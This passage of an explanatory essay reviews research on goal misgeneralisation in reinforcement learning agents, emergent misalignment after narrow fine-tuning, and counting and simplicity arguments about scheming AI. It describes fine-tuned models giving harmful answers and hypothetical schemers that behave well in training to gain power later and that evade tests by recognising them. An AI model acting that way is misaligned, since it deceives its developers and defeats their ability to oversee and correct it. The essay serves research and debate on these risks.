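*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it to learn, even when the groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Different goals can earn the same reward in training, just as different rules can fit the same labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent remains skilful in a new setting but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal.

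Langosco and colleagues' main example is the video game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It therefore probably got most of those coins because they happened to be in its way.

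Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed only in the rightmost 20%. The training levels already varied in many other ways, but this did not help because it never moved the coin away from the end of the level.

Sometimes only the designer's intention determines which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward in training was equally consistent with "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing".

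Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed policy without a goal. If the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. The comparison requires a prior over possible rewards and another over policies, so the result can depend on which priors are chosen. An agent also may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chose actions and the part that predicted future reward had learned different proxies for the coin.

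### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The flawed code alone cannot explain the change, because fine-tuning on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

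The fine-tuning data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave harmfully". The broad rule may be simpler for a pretrained model to learn, because the model may already represent harmful behaviour in general. To misbehave in only one subject, it must also learn when not to misbehave.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misbehaviour. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When the two solutions changed the model by the same amount, the broad one reached a lower training loss, and random disturbances raised its loss less. In the terms of earlier sections, it reached a given loss with a smaller norm and was flatter. This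 is good evidence that the broad solution is easier to learn in these models, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from what the models had learned in pretraining.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no run that was clearly better behaved on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that ordinary training strongly favours the broad solution, although a search over schedules could easily miss alternatives. They could also use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence where the misbehaviour appears.

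The effect may be less robust than early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of this came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length, which the researchers had not noticed at first, was a simple cue of the kind that Shah and colleagues studied.

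### From simple solutions to hidden aims

Some AI safety researchers have used counting and simplicity arguments to suggest that future AI systems may have hidden aims. They worry about schemers, models that would behave well in training because this helps them gain power later. A successful schemer would pass every test that a model with the intended aims would pass, so developers could not use the training data to tell them apart.

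Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument in a 2023 report on scheming. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific aims to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term aim, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them. On this argument, there are "more" schemers that do well, so we should expect training to produce one unless something else prevents it. Carlsmith puts more weight on the looser claim that there are many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility therefore deserves serious consideration. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

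The strict version of the counting argument assumes a prior that gives every aim roughly the same weight. As the post *counting arguments in ai safety* explains, counting arguments also assume that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. In machine learning there often is such a reason, because training doesn't pick solutions evenly.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. The experiments with seven-bit functions described earlier support this objection, because on simple targets trained networks did far better than a function picked uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. A uniform prior over functions therefore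 describes training poorly, and nobody has given a good reason why a uniform prior over aims should be better.

One reply is that networks generalise only because researchers spent decades finding methods that work, and nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming. This has some merit, since people chose the architectures and optimisers for their results. But the random-label study found that networks could generalise even without explicit measures against overfitting.

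In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger uses a different prior, in which simpler models are more likely. His argument does not predict that networks always overfit, so the objection about overfitting does not refute it. Hubinger argues that the intended aims may take a lot of information to specify, whereas a schemer can have whatever long-term aim is simplest and work out for itself how to behave in training. But this reasoning takes extra computation, so he expects a preference for fast computation to count against schemers.

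Under a simplicity prior, the total weight of possible schemers depends on both their number and the length of their descriptions. Suppose, as in the description-length bounds, that a model described in l bits has a prior weight of 2^(−l). If there are 1,000 possible schemers, each with a description 10 bits longer than the intended model's, their total weight is 1,000/1,024, or about 98%, of the intended model's. If their descriptions are 20 bits longer, the total is about 0.1%. If they are 10 bits shorter, a single schemer has about 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. Nobody knows how to measure these lengths for the aims of a large network, and they depend on what the network has already learned to represent, so the argument does not yet give a probability.

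Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has aims separate from its behaviour. They think it more likely that training shapes behaviour directly and that people then attribute goals to the network. If so, there may be no hidden aims to count. Their own optimism also relies on a prior, namely that future systems will generalise like past networks. The CoinRun results partly support both sides. Training produced skilled behaviour directed at the wrong goal, but different parts of the agent reflected different goals, and training on a few varied levels largely corrected the error.

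Carlsmith welcomed further criticism of the theoretical arguments but thinks experiments are the most promising source of evidence. One useful experiment would be to train many small agents on tasks where two goals earn the same reward, then test them where the goals require different actions and count how many agents follow each. Under an even prior over goals, the agents should show no consistent preference. Under the simplicity prior above, each extra bit in a goal's description should halve the share of agents that follow it, other things being equal. Repeating this with pretrained models would show how much earlier learning changes the result.

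Such an experiment would test the priors but could not detect a schemer, because it relies on an agent showing its goal when that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. A schemer that recognised the test would behave as if it had the intended goal. Detecting one would take either a test that the model could not tell from real use or a way to read its goals from its internal workings.
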